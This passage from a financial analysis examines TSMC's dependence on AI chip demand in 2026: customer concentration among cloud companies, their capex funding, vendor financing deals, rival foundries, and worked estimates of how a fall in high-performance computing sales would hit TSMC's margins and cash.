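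News reports gave two reasons for the fall, neither related to TSMC's own business. Deutscher traced it to a post on X about the debts of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power. Investors sold shares in CoreWeave and similar companies, then in their hardware suppliers. Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory for AI accelerators, fell more than 8%, and Intel was down 6.6% at one point. Chip stocks recovered some of their losses after Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling.

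Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers 6th steepest daily point loss led by tech stocks* (2026) attributed the fall to interest rates instead. US inflation had come in higher than expected, and dealers feared the Federal Reserve would raise rates. Taiwan's main share index lost more than 1,600 points that day. The two explanations are compatible, because higher rates do the most harm to companies that borrow heavily, including some that are building AI data centres. TSMC fell much less than the memory makers, which suggests investors were worried about AI spending in general and not about TSMC in particular.

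The shares kept falling in the following weeks while sales rose. On 10 November TSMC reported revenue of NT$586.9 billion for October, about $18 billion. This was 14.7% more than in September and 59.7% more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025*), and 14% above the previous monthly record, set in August. The shares closed that day at NT$2,285, 6% lower than on the day TSMC published its results in October. The US-listed shares then lost 9.7% in the three trading days to 16 November (Phillips, 2026, *Taiwan Semiconductor Booked a Record NT$587 Billion Month*).

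October brought in about 34% of the revenue TSMC expected for the quarter. To reach the midpoint of its guidance, the company needed an average of about NT$554 billion a month in November and December, less than October's revenue. In *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, 黃 (2026) attributed October's record revenue to orders for new iPhones as well as to AI.

TSMC's monthly reports do not break down revenue by category, so HPC's share for the fourth quarter will not be known until January 2027. If total revenue reaches $53.3 billion, phone revenue rises 11% as it did in the same quarter of 2025, and the smaller categories stay level, HPC would make up about 70%. A stronger iPhone season could lower that share, but phone revenue would have to rise about 30%, to $12.8 billion, to bring it back to 66%.

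## How far TSMC depends on a few buyers of AI chips

TSMC had 534 customers in 2025, but most of its AI revenue ultimately comes from five cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. TSMC is unlikely to lose much of this business to a rival soon, because no other manufacturer could take over making most of their chips within the next two years. The bigger risk is that the cloud companies buy fewer chips overall. The four largest plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, and two of them are already spending more cash than their operations bring in.

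### The ten largest customers

TSMC's ten largest customers accounted for 68% of its revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, according to its annual filings.

| Share of TSMC's revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest customers | 36% | 34% | 36% |
| Third to tenth largest | 34% | 42% | 42% (assumed) |
| Ten largest together | 70% | 76% | about 78% (estimate) |
| All other customers | 30% | 24% | about 22% (estimate) |

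Customers ranked third to tenth accounted for all of the increase in 2024. The 2025 estimate assumes that customers in those ranks kept their share. On that basis, the 524 customers outside the top ten paid TSMC an average of about $51 million each, while Nvidia paid about $23 billion.

In its annual filing with US regulators, TSMC warns that losing one or more of its top customers, or a large cut in their orders, could hurt its results. The causes it lists include competition, mergers, new chip designs, a switch to other manufacturers and customers using up their inventory. Such warnings are standard. The accompanying figure for the top ten customers misses an important part of the risk, because several of them sell to the same cloud companies and their orders could fall together.

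### Who pays for the chips

The chain of buyers does not end with the cloud companies, which rent computing power to AI developers such as OpenAI.

| Accelerator | Who pays TSMC | Main buyers | Examples of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's GPUs | Nvidia | All five cloud companies, and smaller ones such as CoreWeave | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's own services |
| AMD's GPUs | AMD | Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | OpenAI, Meta's own services |
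| Google's TPU | Probably Broadcom | Alphabet | Anthropic, Google's own services |
| Amazon's Trainium | Amazon or its design partners | Amazon | Anthropic, Amazon's own services |

TSMC has at least four separate sources of accelerator orders, but they share many buyers and users. If Microsoft bought fewer accelerators, both Nvidia and AMD would probably order less from TSMC.

The AI developers are even more concentrated. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, according to the companies' announcements. Within the same few weeks Anthropic announced that it would buy $30 billion of services from Microsoft and use up to a million of Google's TPUs. A serious setback at either developer could leave several cloud companies with spare capacity at once.

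Cloud companies also use many of the chips themselves. In TSMC's January call, Wei said one of these companies had told him that AI was improving its social media software and bringing in more users. Advertising revenue can pay for such computing even if AI developers run short of money.

TSMC receives a small part of what the cloud companies spend. AI data centres' estimated share of its revenue is about 31% for the first quarter of 2026 and 37% for the third. An average of 35% for the year would be about $62 billion, or 8% of the four largest cloud companies' planned spending. Given the uncertainty in those estimates, the figure could be anywhere from 6% to 11%. TSMC's share of all AI data-centre spending must be lower, since Oracle, CoreWeave and others also buy AI chips.

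### How the cloud companies fund their spending

The four largest cloud companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026, they planned to spend up to $740 billion that year, based on the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

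| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 (US$ billion) | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 220 | 30% |
| Alphabet | up to 205 | 28% |
| Microsoft | about 170 | 23% |
| Meta | up to 145 | 20% |
| Total | up to 740 | 100% |

That would be an increase of up to 80% in one year. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses and delivery equipment, but AI data centres account for most of the growth. No company outside this small group could easily replace a buyer that spends $150 billion or $200 billion a year.

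Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. The building boom has pushed free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, below zero at Alphabet and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because its accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years, while the cash goes out during construction. But it has to cover the gap by using savings, borrowing or bringing in partners.

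In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital for a large data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture, and Meta agreed to rent the site. Arrangements like this reduce the cash a company needs upfront but commit it to years of payments.

The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg count, put the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion by late October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. It offers TSMC less security than its size suggests, because a company that must pay rent on a building for 20 years can still delay its next order of accelerators. If money became tight, chips not yet ordered would be among the easier things to cut.

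Outside funding also gives lenders and investors more influence over demand for chips. When Alphabet paid for data centres from its advertising income, its managers could keep building through a bad year. A company that depends on the bond market may have to slow down when interest rates rise, even if its managers still want more computing power. Chip shares fell in October 2026 amid worries about interest rates and CoreWeave's debts, which is consistent with this concern.

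TSMC could be left with too much capacity even if AI spending doesn't fall, because it is building factories for customers who expect to buy more chips each year. If the four companies spent another $740 billion in 2027, for example, their spending would be flat.

### How TSMC checks the demand

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. His checks on that demand cover three things that could go wrong:

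- **Money.** In January Wei described the cloud companies as "very rich". By October Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, so that reassurance had become weaker.
- **Power and equipment.** One cloud company told him that it had started planning its electricity supply five or six years earlier. TSMC also looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and Wei said in January that everything was fine so far.
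- **Construction.** TSMC checks the buildings and racks of AI data centres, and its own teams were inspecting US sites by October.

TSMC took the same position in October despite worries about funding. It said it had seen no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). The company said it had considered the cloud companies' budgets, finances, construction and power supply, and still expected demand to exceed what it could make.

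These checks are better than relying on orders alone. They are most useful for the next year or so, because inspectors can see whether a building has a roof and a power connection. They are much less useful for 2029, when some of the factories TSMC is now planning will still be new, because few of the data centres that would use those factories' chips exist yet.

Even the near-term outlook is mixed. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cited a June report that work had started on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. Some of the rest may have been speculative projects, and the large cloud companies may be more reliable builders than most. Still, a data centre where work had not begun by June had little chance of opening that year.

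A delay of that kind would reach TSMC slowly. Sean (2026) points out in *TSMC's record October* that chipmakers are paid when goods ship, while buyers earn nothing until the data centre has power. According to 张's transcript of the October call, TSMC's customers owe it the equivalent of 28 days of sales, so it has little money at risk in chips it has already delivered. But its revenue can keep rising for months after buyers run into trouble, so its sales give little early warning of that trouble.

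In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said he thought TSMC's exposure to its five largest customers was becoming larger than ever. Wei answered, "No, that's not our concern." He said he was happy to see large customers grow and that the AI industry also had many new players.

Wei has a point about new chip designers. Creative Strategies expected Broadcom's payments to TSMC to grow much faster than Nvidia's in 2026. Having more designers protects TSMC if one makes a bad product, because the cloud companies can buy from another and TSMC would probably make those chips too. But it offers little protection if the cloud companies cut their budgets, because the designers share customers. Broadcom's growth comes mainly from Google's TPU, and Alphabet is also one of the main buyers of Nvidia's accelerators.

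### Why orders may overstate demand

Customers' forecasts can add up to more chips than the market needs even when every customer is honest, as Wei acknowledged in July. Suppose the cloud companies will need 10 million accelerators next year. Three chip designers expect to win 60%, 35% and 25% of the market, and plan their orders accordingly. Each forecast may be reasonable, but together they come to 12 million chips, 20% more than the cloud companies will need.

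Shortages also give buyers a reason to order more than they need. A buyer that needs 1,000 chips and expects to receive only 70% of its order will ask for about 1,430. When other buyers do the same, each receives a smaller fraction of its order and has to ask for still more. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this as a "rationing game" in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997).

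This makes the size of a shortage hard to interpret. Even if real need is only slightly above supply, orders can keep growing as buyers react to one another. Once supply catches up, the buyer that ordered 1,430 chips goes back to ordering 1,000, and orders even fewer while it uses up any surplus. TSMC's 2023 slump followed a similar pattern after the pandemic shortages.

In July Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said that analysts generally assumed demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was larger. Wei gave no number but called it "very big". Some of the gap could be duplicate or precautionary orders if Wei was relying on customers' requests. TSMC's own assessment would be better evidence of real need, though still uncertain.

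Buyers are less likely to over-order AI chips than standard parts, for two reasons. A wafer of Nvidia chips is of no use to anyone else, so cancelling an order is expensive. Accelerators also need scarce memory and packaging, which makes it difficult for buyers to stockpile finished products.

Prepayments give TSMC limited protection. At the end of 2025 they came to about $6 billion, or roughly 12 days of its expected revenue for 2026.

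Another reason for doubt is that some chip designers help to pay for their own sales. Several such deals date from late 2025:

- Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. A letter of intent is a plan and not a binding contract.
- AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, partly by buying AMD accelerators.
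- Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, when Anthropic committed itself to buying $30 billion of computing services from Microsoft.
- Nvidia agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, in a deal worth up to $6.3 billion.

Under these arrangements, money that Nvidia invests can return to it as sales. Nvidia invests in a developer, the developer rents computing power from a cloud company, the cloud company buys Nvidia accelerators to provide it, and Nvidia orders more chips from TSMC. If TSMC earns about $2,000 from a B200 that sells for $35,000, it earns about $570 million from every $10 billion of accelerators bought this way.

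Such an investment can be sound, since the developer may build a profitable business with the chips. But the financing and the orders can disappear together. If accelerator sales fell, Nvidia would have less money to invest in its customers when they needed it most, and their purchases would fall further. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s. When many of those customers failed, the equipment makers lost loans as well as future sales.

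The amounts of customer financing are still modest compared with the cloud companies' own spending. The $100 billion that Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI over several years is less than the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in an average three months of 2026. Customer financing matters most for developers and smaller cloud companies, which have no advertising or software profits to draw on.

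When Fontanelli asked whether TSMC might invest in its customers' customers, Wei said that so far the company did not make "this kind of financial arrangement". If an AI developer failed, TSMC would lose orders but not an investment.

### Whether the buyers can go elsewhere

Nvidia would have more trouble replacing TSMC than TSMC would have replacing Nvidia. TSMC produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Georgia Asian Times' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). Nvidia would have almost no accelerators to sell without TSMC, while TSMC would lose about a fifth of its revenue without Nvidia.

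Moving a chip to another manufacturer takes years because each manufacturer's process has its own design rules. The customer has to learn the new process, make test chips and redesign the product before it can increase production. In January Wei said this preparation takes two to three years, followed by another one or two to reach high volume. In July he put the total at about five years. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, but the steps he described are real.

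TSMC's prices also give the buyers of AI chips little reason to leave. A 10% increase in what TSMC charges for a B200 would add about $200 to the chip's cost, less than 1% of its selling price. A cloud company would lose far more than that in revenue by waiting for chips. In October, supply-chain sources thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

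Wei has limited his use of that power. Hariharan suggested in July that TSMC should be able to earn more than memory makers because it has so few competitors. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, but said customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase. That is certainly true of phone companies. Nvidia could probably absorb a large increase on its accelerators, but it would then have a stronger reason to help a rival manufacturer succeed.

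Three possible alternatives were drawing attention in 2026:

| Company or project | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | US government support and existing US factories | Little history of making leading chips for other companies |
| Samsung | Large profits from memory chips and a new factory in Texas | Has to win back customers' trust in its advanced processes |
| Terafab | Guaranteed demand from Elon Musk's companies | No experience of making advanced chips |

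The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company a month later. Intel also began production on its advanced 18A process that year, starting with its own PC processors. In January 2026, Wei called Intel a "formidable" competitor and said TSMC did not underestimate its progress, but added that money alone was not enough to compete.

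Packaging may be an easier way for Intel to win AI customers. Haas Liu of Bank of America asked in July whether Intel's EMIB-T packaging could lead those customers to buy its wafers too. Wei said the two businesses were separate, arguing that otherwise the packaging company ASE would already compete with TSMC in making wafers. The comparison is only partly convincing because Intel, unlike ASE, has advanced wafer factories to offer its packaging customers. TSMC also has a technical lead in very large packages. In October Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and that he believed no other company could do so, according to 张.

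In July 2025 Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033, and Elon Musk identified the buyer as Tesla. Tesla is also a TSMC customer, so the deal shows that a large buyer can use both manufacturers. But spread evenly, the contract is worth only about $2 billion a year, or little more than 1% of TSMC's expected revenue for 2026.

Terafab might work with TSMC, but in October the two sides disagreed about who would control the factory. *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (黃, 2026) reports that Musk had said his companies would build and run the factory and that TSMC might rent part of it. Wei was open to different forms of cooperation but insisted that TSMC operate any factory it used.

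An agreement on Wei's terms could suit TSMC well, since TSMC would gain capacity while avoiding much of the financial risk if Musk's companies paid for the buildings and equipment. But if Musk kept control, Terafab could learn from working with TSMC and eventually become a competitor. Neither outcome would affect the supply of AI chips much in the next year or two.

For now, the shortage may help these rivals more than their own technology does. Hariharan pointed out in July that a long shortage is not good for a market leader, because customers who cannot get enough chips have a reason to support a competitor. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked whether rivals might also buy more of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require. ASML, the only company that makes them, had just announced plans to expand production for 2028. Wei talked about technology, manufacturing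 skill and customers' trust in his answer, but did not address whether rivals might buy more machines.

TSMC is responding to the shortage by building much faster. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, 박 reports. At a technology event in 2026, TSMC showed a plan to expand 2 nm capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and in July Wei said the figure had since increased. Analysts' forecasts for capital spending in 2027 averaged about $75 billion, according to 张, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Together with the $60–64 billion planned for 2026, the average forecast would bring spending over the two years to about $135–139 billion, compared with $101 billion over the previous three.

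In October Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others. This policy makes it harder for Intel and Samsung to win customers, but it also means TSMC would lose more if it has overestimated AI demand. If orders for advanced chips stopped, TSMC would have little other use for an advanced factory, whereas a cloud company that stops buying accelerators can keep using the ones it has.

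TSMC can still slow down its plans for factories it has not yet built and equipped. It has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including $100 billion added in July, but Wei told analysts that the schedule would depend on the market. Nearly 20 factories were already under construction in October, and Wei expects TSMC's capacity to grow significantly in 2028 and 2029. By then ASML should be producing more machines, and customers that began testing Intel's or Samsung's processes in 2025 could be ready to make chips with them. TSMC would then have more factories to fill while its buyers had more choice of supplier.

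## What a fall in AI spending would do to TSMC's profits

A fall in AI spending would reduce TSMC's profit by a larger percentage than its sales, because most of its production costs would remain. If high-performance computing (HPC) sales had been a quarter lower in the third quarter of 2026 and TSMC had cut no production costs, its gross margin would have been about 59.5% instead of 66.4%. If HPC sales had halved, the margin would have been about 49%. TSMC would have made a large profit in both cases. But its depreciation will keep rising as new factories open, so the same fall in sales would reduce profit more in 2027 or 2028.

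### Why profit falls faster than sales

TSMC's depreciation stays the same when its machines are idle. Suppose a machine costs $200 million and depreciates evenly over five years, or $40 million a year. If it processes 200,000 wafers a year, depreciation is $200 per wafer. If orders halve, depreciation per wafer rises to $400.

Five years is a realistic accounting life for TSMC's tools. On TSMC's April call, Haas Liu of Bank of America noted that 3 nm production began in late 2022 and that some of the equipment used for it would be fully depreciated by 2027. TSMC depreciates its main factory buildings over 20 years, and their clean rooms and power systems over 10.

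Depreciation was NT$196.2 billion (about $6.2 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Most of it was counted in the cost of making chips, and the rest mainly in research and administration.

| Production cost, second quarter of 2026 | NT$ billion | Share | Would it fall with orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
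| Depreciation | 183.8 | 45% | No |
| Pay and benefits | 77.1 | 19% | Slightly, because bonuses depend on profit |
| Everything else, such as materials, energy and maintenance | 149.1 | 36% | Partly |
| Total | 410.1 | 100% | |

If orders fell, TSMC could buy fewer chemicals and blank wafers, but some of its long-term contracts for materials, services and energy set minimum quantities. It could also cut staff, though it would need trained engineers again when orders recovered.

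Depreciation within production costs rose 21% between the first and second quarters, while revenue rose 12%. TSMC had brought NT$1,135 billion of machinery into use in the first half of 2026, more than three times as much as in the first half of 2025. Even so, total depreciation for the half-year was almost the same as a year earlier, because older tools had been fully depreciated. All of the increase Huang forecast for 2026 would therefore have to come in the second half.

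Depreciation is heaviest on the newest nodes. Huang said in April that a node's gross margins are "generally very high" once its equipment is fully depreciated. An idle 7 nm line may therefore cost TSMC little beyond the lost sales, but TSMC would still have to depreciate nearly the full purchase price of an idle 2 nm line. AI accelerators are moving to 3 nm and 2 nm, so a fall in AI orders would leave TSMC with spare capacity on its most expensive nodes.

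### What TSMC has committed to build

| Period | Capital spending (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 40.9 |
| 2026, budget set in January | 52–56 |
| 2026, budget set in July | 60–64 |
| First nine months of 2026, actual | 40.6 |

TSMC spent almost as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. In October it kept its 2026 budget at $60–64 billion, which leaves $19–23 billion for the fourth quarter, more than it spent in any of the previous three quarters. On TSMC's July call, Wei attributed that month's budget increase to rising demand and higher tool prices, so some of the extra money will not add capacity.

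TSMC's 2026 capital budget is about 35% of the revenue it expects for the year, even though revenue is growing by about 44%. Capital spending had been around 30% of revenue over the previous three years, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). Between 70% and 80% of the 2026 budget is for advanced nodes, about 10% for specialty technologies, and 10–20% for packaging, testing, masks and other items.

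TSMC is building new factories for both 3 nm and 2 nm chips. 张's transcript of the October call gives the latest dates for the 3 nm factories.

| New 3 nm factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory announced in October | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

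A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and longer to reach full output. If AI orders fell in early 2027, the first Tainan factory and the second Arizona one would open during the slump. If TSMC starts building a factory in late 2026, it will probably not be ready until 2029, long after most of today's orders have been filled or cancelled.

The $265 billion planned for Arizona is more flexible because it has no fixed schedule. It equals more than four years of TSMC's total capital spending at the 2026 rate. But slowing down could have a cost, because TSMC's subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, Japan and China have signed government grant agreements that include construction timelines.

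TSMC can avoid most of a factory's cost if it stops before installing the machinery. The machinery it owned at the end of June 2026 had originally cost NT$7.3 trillion, and its buildings NT$1.5 trillion. An empty building is therefore a fairly cheap way to keep the option of expanding later.

But much of the equipment has already arrived. In June TSMC had NT$1,033 billion (about $32 billion) of equipment and buildings that it was still installing or building. Once these assets are ready for use, they will add to depreciation, whether or not TSMC has orders for them. TSMC also owed contractors and equipment suppliers NT$291 billion, up from NT$178 billion six months earlier.

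### A worked example

The effect of lower HPC sales on TSMC's profits can be estimated from its results for the third quarter of 2026, assuming that prices, production costs and sales in other categories stay the same.

1. Revenue was $46.7 billion and gross margin was 66.4%, so production cost was 33.6% of revenue, or $15.7 billion.
2. HPC was 68% of revenue, or $31.8 billion. A quarter of that is $7.9 billion.
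3. Without it, revenue would have been $38.8 billion.
4. Subtracting the same $15.7 billion of cost leaves a gross profit of $23.1 billion, which is 59.5% of revenue.

| Third quarter of 2026 (US$ billion) | Actual | HPC sales 25% lower | HPC sales 50% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46.7 | 38.8 | 30.8 |
| Production cost | 15.7 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Gross profit | 31.0 | 23.1 | 15.1 |
| Gross margin | 66.4% | 59.5% | 49% |
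| Operating profit | 27.4 | 19.5 | 11.5 |
| Change in revenue | | −17% | −34% |
| Change in operating profit | | −29% | −58% |

Operating profit, which also subtracts research, administration and marketing costs, falls about 1.7 times as fast as revenue if those costs stay unchanged, as the example assumes. TSMC would have made an operating loss only if HPC sales had fallen by more than about 86%.

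Both cases imply severe falls in AI spending. By the middle estimate for the third quarter, AI data centres brought in about 37% of TSMC's revenue, or $17 billion. If sales of PC, console and ordinary server chips held steady, losing a quarter of HPC sales would remove nearly half of that AI revenue, and losing half of HPC sales would remove more than 90% of it. The second case is therefore closer to a collapse in AI orders, or to a slump that also hits ordinary computers. The estimate of AI revenue is uncertain, but even at the top of its range, halving HPC sales would remove more than 70% of AI revenue.

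TSMC said in January that it could achieve a gross margin of 56% or higher "through the cycle", meaning over good and bad years together. In the example, HPC sales would have to fall about 35% to bring the margin down to 56%. Total revenue would then be about the same as in the first quarter of 2026, when the margin was 66%. The margin would be ten points lower on the same sales because TSMC's production costs have grown since then.

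### Adding savings and future depreciation

The assumption that TSMC could cut no production costs overstates the fall in profits. If the 36% of those costs that isn't depreciation or pay fell in line with revenue, TSMC would save about $1 billion a quarter in the milder case and $1.9 billion in the severe one. It probably couldn't save more than that quickly on those costs, because it has supply contracts and a clean room uses power even when half empty.

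Future depreciation has the opposite effect. TSMC said in January that its capital spending totaled $167 billion in the five years to 2025. If it spends $62 billion in 2026 and $75 billion in 2027, the average of analysts' forecasts, the total for the five years to 2027 will be $238 billion, or 42% more. If depreciation grows in proportion, it will add about $2.5 billion a quarter to production costs compared with the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter's costs probably already included some of that increase, so a reasonable estimate for the rest is about $2 billion a quarter.

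| Gross margin under different assumptions | HPC sales 25% lower | HPC sales 50% lower |
|---|---|---|
| No change in production cost | 59.5% | 49% |
| Savings on materials, energy and other items | 62% | 55% |
| $2 billion more depreciation | 54% | 43% |
| Both | 57% | 49% |

The two corrections almost cancel out in the severe case, so the simple calculation gives a fair idea of the margin around 2028 if HPC sales fell to half their level in the third quarter of 2026. The margin would probably be higher in the first few months of a slump, because TSMC would be saving on materials and much of the new equipment would not yet be depreciating.

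Lower prices would make the result worse. Customers would have more bargaining power if TSMC had idle production lines, and a price cut reduces revenue without reducing costs. If HPC sales fell by a quarter and TSMC also charged 5% less for everything it still sold, the 59.5% margin would drop to about 57%. Huang has called TSMC's pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", which suggests it would resist large cuts in a slump, just as it says it avoids sudden increases in a shortage.

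Overseas factories also lower the margin because they cost more to run than those in Taiwan. In October, Huang expected them to take nearly two percentage points off TSMC's gross margin in 2026 and three to four points in the following years. He hopes to narrow the cost gap as the Arizona site grows. A slump would make that harder, because TSMC would spread the site's costs over fewer wafers.

### The slumps of 2001 and 2008–09

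TSMC had two much deeper slumps than the one in 2023. In 2001 the dot-com crash left its customers with large stocks of unsold chips. In late 2008 the financial crisis led electronics companies to cut orders abruptly.

| | 2000 to 2001 | Third quarter of 2008 to first quarter of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales (NT$ billion) | 166 to 126 | 93.0 to 39.5 |
| Change in sales | −24% | −58% |
| Utilisation | From full to about half | To well under half |
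| Gross margin | About 46% to about 27% | About 46% to 19% |
| Margin if production cost had not changed | About 29% | −27% |

The last row applies the worked example's method to each slump. The result is close for 2001, when TSMC's production costs hardly changed even though sales fell by a quarter. Depreciation on new factories probably offset TSMC's savings on materials. The 2023 slump was similar, with costs rising while sales fell.

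The method is far too pessimistic for 2008–09. TSMC's production costs fell by more than a third in two quarters, which kept its gross margin positive. For every 10% of sales it lost, costs fell about 6%. If TSMC could repeat that today, its margin would still be about 60% after HPC sales halved. But TSMC had little new depreciation to absorb in that crisis because its capital spending beforehand was modest, at about $2 billion in 2008, whereas its present building programme looks more like that of 2001.

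The two slumps also ended differently. Sales in 2009 recovered quickly, because phone and PC makers had cut orders by more than their own sales had fallen and soon needed to restock. By the third quarter sales were back to NT$89.9 billion, only 3% below the same quarter of 2008, according to RTTNews. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, returned as chief executive in June 2009. He raised capital spending to $5.9 billion in 2010, more than twice the 2009 level, which gave TSMC new capacity in time for the smartphone boom.

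An AI slump might last longer than a slump in phones and PCs. If cloud companies have built too many data centres, they may not need more accelerators for a year or two. Hundreds of millions of people replace their phones and PCs at different times, whereas a few cloud companies could all stop buying at once.

TSMC is better placed now in other respects. Both earlier slumps hit almost every kind of chip, while a fall limited to AI would leave phone, car and ordinary computer chips largely unaffected. TSMC's gross margin is also 20 percentage points higher than in 2000 or 2008. The same percentage fall in sales would take fewer points off that margin, because production costs are now a third of revenue instead of more than half.

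A full order book is less reassuring, because TSMC's factories were also full in 2000 and about half their capacity was idle a year later. They are nearly full again, as TSMC planned to ship 16–17 million wafers in 2026 from a capacity of 17–18 million.

### How much of the capacity TSMC could refill

In July, analysts were assuming that demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30–50% above supply. If they were right, demand could fall by between 23% and 33% before TSMC had spare capacity at those nodes. A small cut in AI budgets might therefore shorten the queue without reducing TSMC's sales.

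Unmet demand may protect TSMC less than it appears to. Some of it may be duplicate orders, which customers would cancel first. New factories will also narrow the gap between demand and capacity, even if demand holds. Wei attributes the growth in demand to AI, so customers waiting for capacity would probably cut their orders for the same reasons as customers already receiving chips.

TSMC can also move work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. If a fall in AI orders freed some 3 nm capacity, TSMC could stop converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm and use the free capacity for other customers. That would save the cost of conversion and keep tools from sitting idle at one node while another was short of capacity.

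But flexible tools help only if some node still has more orders than it can fill. Wei has not included 2 nm in this arrangement. That node uses a new type of transistor, so its production lines are probably harder to share with older nodes.

Phone and PC companies are the most obvious customers for the freed wafers. Many already use TSMC's 3 nm process, so they would not have to redesign their products for a different manufacturer. But to replace the $7.9 billion lost in the milder example, TSMC's phone revenue would have to rise about 80%, and phone companies could not sell that many more phones.

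Sales of phone and PC chips would make up some of the loss. Expensive memory has been hurting sales of phones and PCs, and AI data centres use a great deal of memory. If AI spending fell, memory would probably become cheaper, and phone and PC makers could lower their prices or put more advanced processors in cheaper models. TSMC's gain would take several quarters and be much smaller than its loss.

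CoWoS packaging, nearly all of which goes to accelerators, has the fewest other uses. Phones do not need several large processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on one base, and TSMC packages many phone chips with a cheaper method called InFO. Some network chips and server processors could use spare CoWoS capacity, but many of these chips also go into AI data centres.

TSMC's packaging revenue would fall at nearly the same rate as accelerator sales. Its margin would suffer less than the lost revenue suggests, because packaging needs less equipment than making wafers. Packaging, testing, masks and other items make up $6–13 billion of the 2026 capital budget, compared with at least $42 billion for advanced nodes. TSMC also outsources some packaging and could bring part of that work back to fill its own lines.

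It is less clear whether TSMC could reuse its production lines for A16, a version of the 2 nm process, if AI spending fell. A16 delivers power from the back of the chip, and TSMC describes it as best suited to certain HPC products with complex wiring and high power needs. Phone companies are unlikely to want much of it. If the A16 lines share most of their tools with ordinary 2 nm lines, TSMC could switch some of them to phone chips, but it has not published how much they have in common.

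Wafers already in production are a further risk. TSMC held NT$284 billion of unfinished chips in June 2026, 51% more than in December. A half-finished Nvidia wafer has no other buyer. Customers may have to pay for wafers they cancel after production starts, but TSMC does not publish those terms.

### Prepayments and cash

Customers' prepayments grew from NT$189.9 billion in December 2025 to NT$234.2 billion (about $7.3 billion) at the end of June 2026. The June total is slightly less than the HPC revenue TSMC would lose in one quarter of the milder example. The part TSMC classes as long-term more than doubled, to NT$92.4 billion, which suggests customers were reserving capacity further ahead.

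Prepayments give customers a reason to keep their orders, but TSMC cannot count them as profit and records them as a liability. Once a customer has met the terms of the agreement, the two sides decide whether TSMC refunds the money or subtracts it from later bills. TSMC does not state in its accounts what happens if a customer breaks the agreement. In a long slump, it might be lenient because it would want the same customers back afterwards.

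TSMC's own cash and securities are a much larger cushion, at $110 billion in the middle of 2026 and $126 billion by the end of September. It owed about $31 billion on its bonds in June, so it could have repaid them all and kept most of this money.

In the severe example, where HPC sales halve, TSMC would have an operating profit of about $11.5 billion a quarter. Adding back $6.2 billion of depreciation, which uses no cash, and subtracting about $2 billion of tax leaves nearly $16 billion. Capital spending at the 2026 rate would use all of that, and dividends of NT$7 a share each quarter would cost another $5.7 billion.

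TSMC would therefore be short by roughly $6 billion a quarter if it kept both its building programme and its dividend. Even after setting aside enough to repay its bonds, it could cover that gap for nearly four years, or longer if it delayed new factories.

TSMC's cash would let it keep developing new nodes through a slump, and makes a forced sale of factories or a rescue by lenders very unlikely. It would not protect the company's profit margin, because tools depreciate even when idle. Cash could also let TSMC keep building for longer than demand justified, and each extra factory would add to its later depreciation expense.
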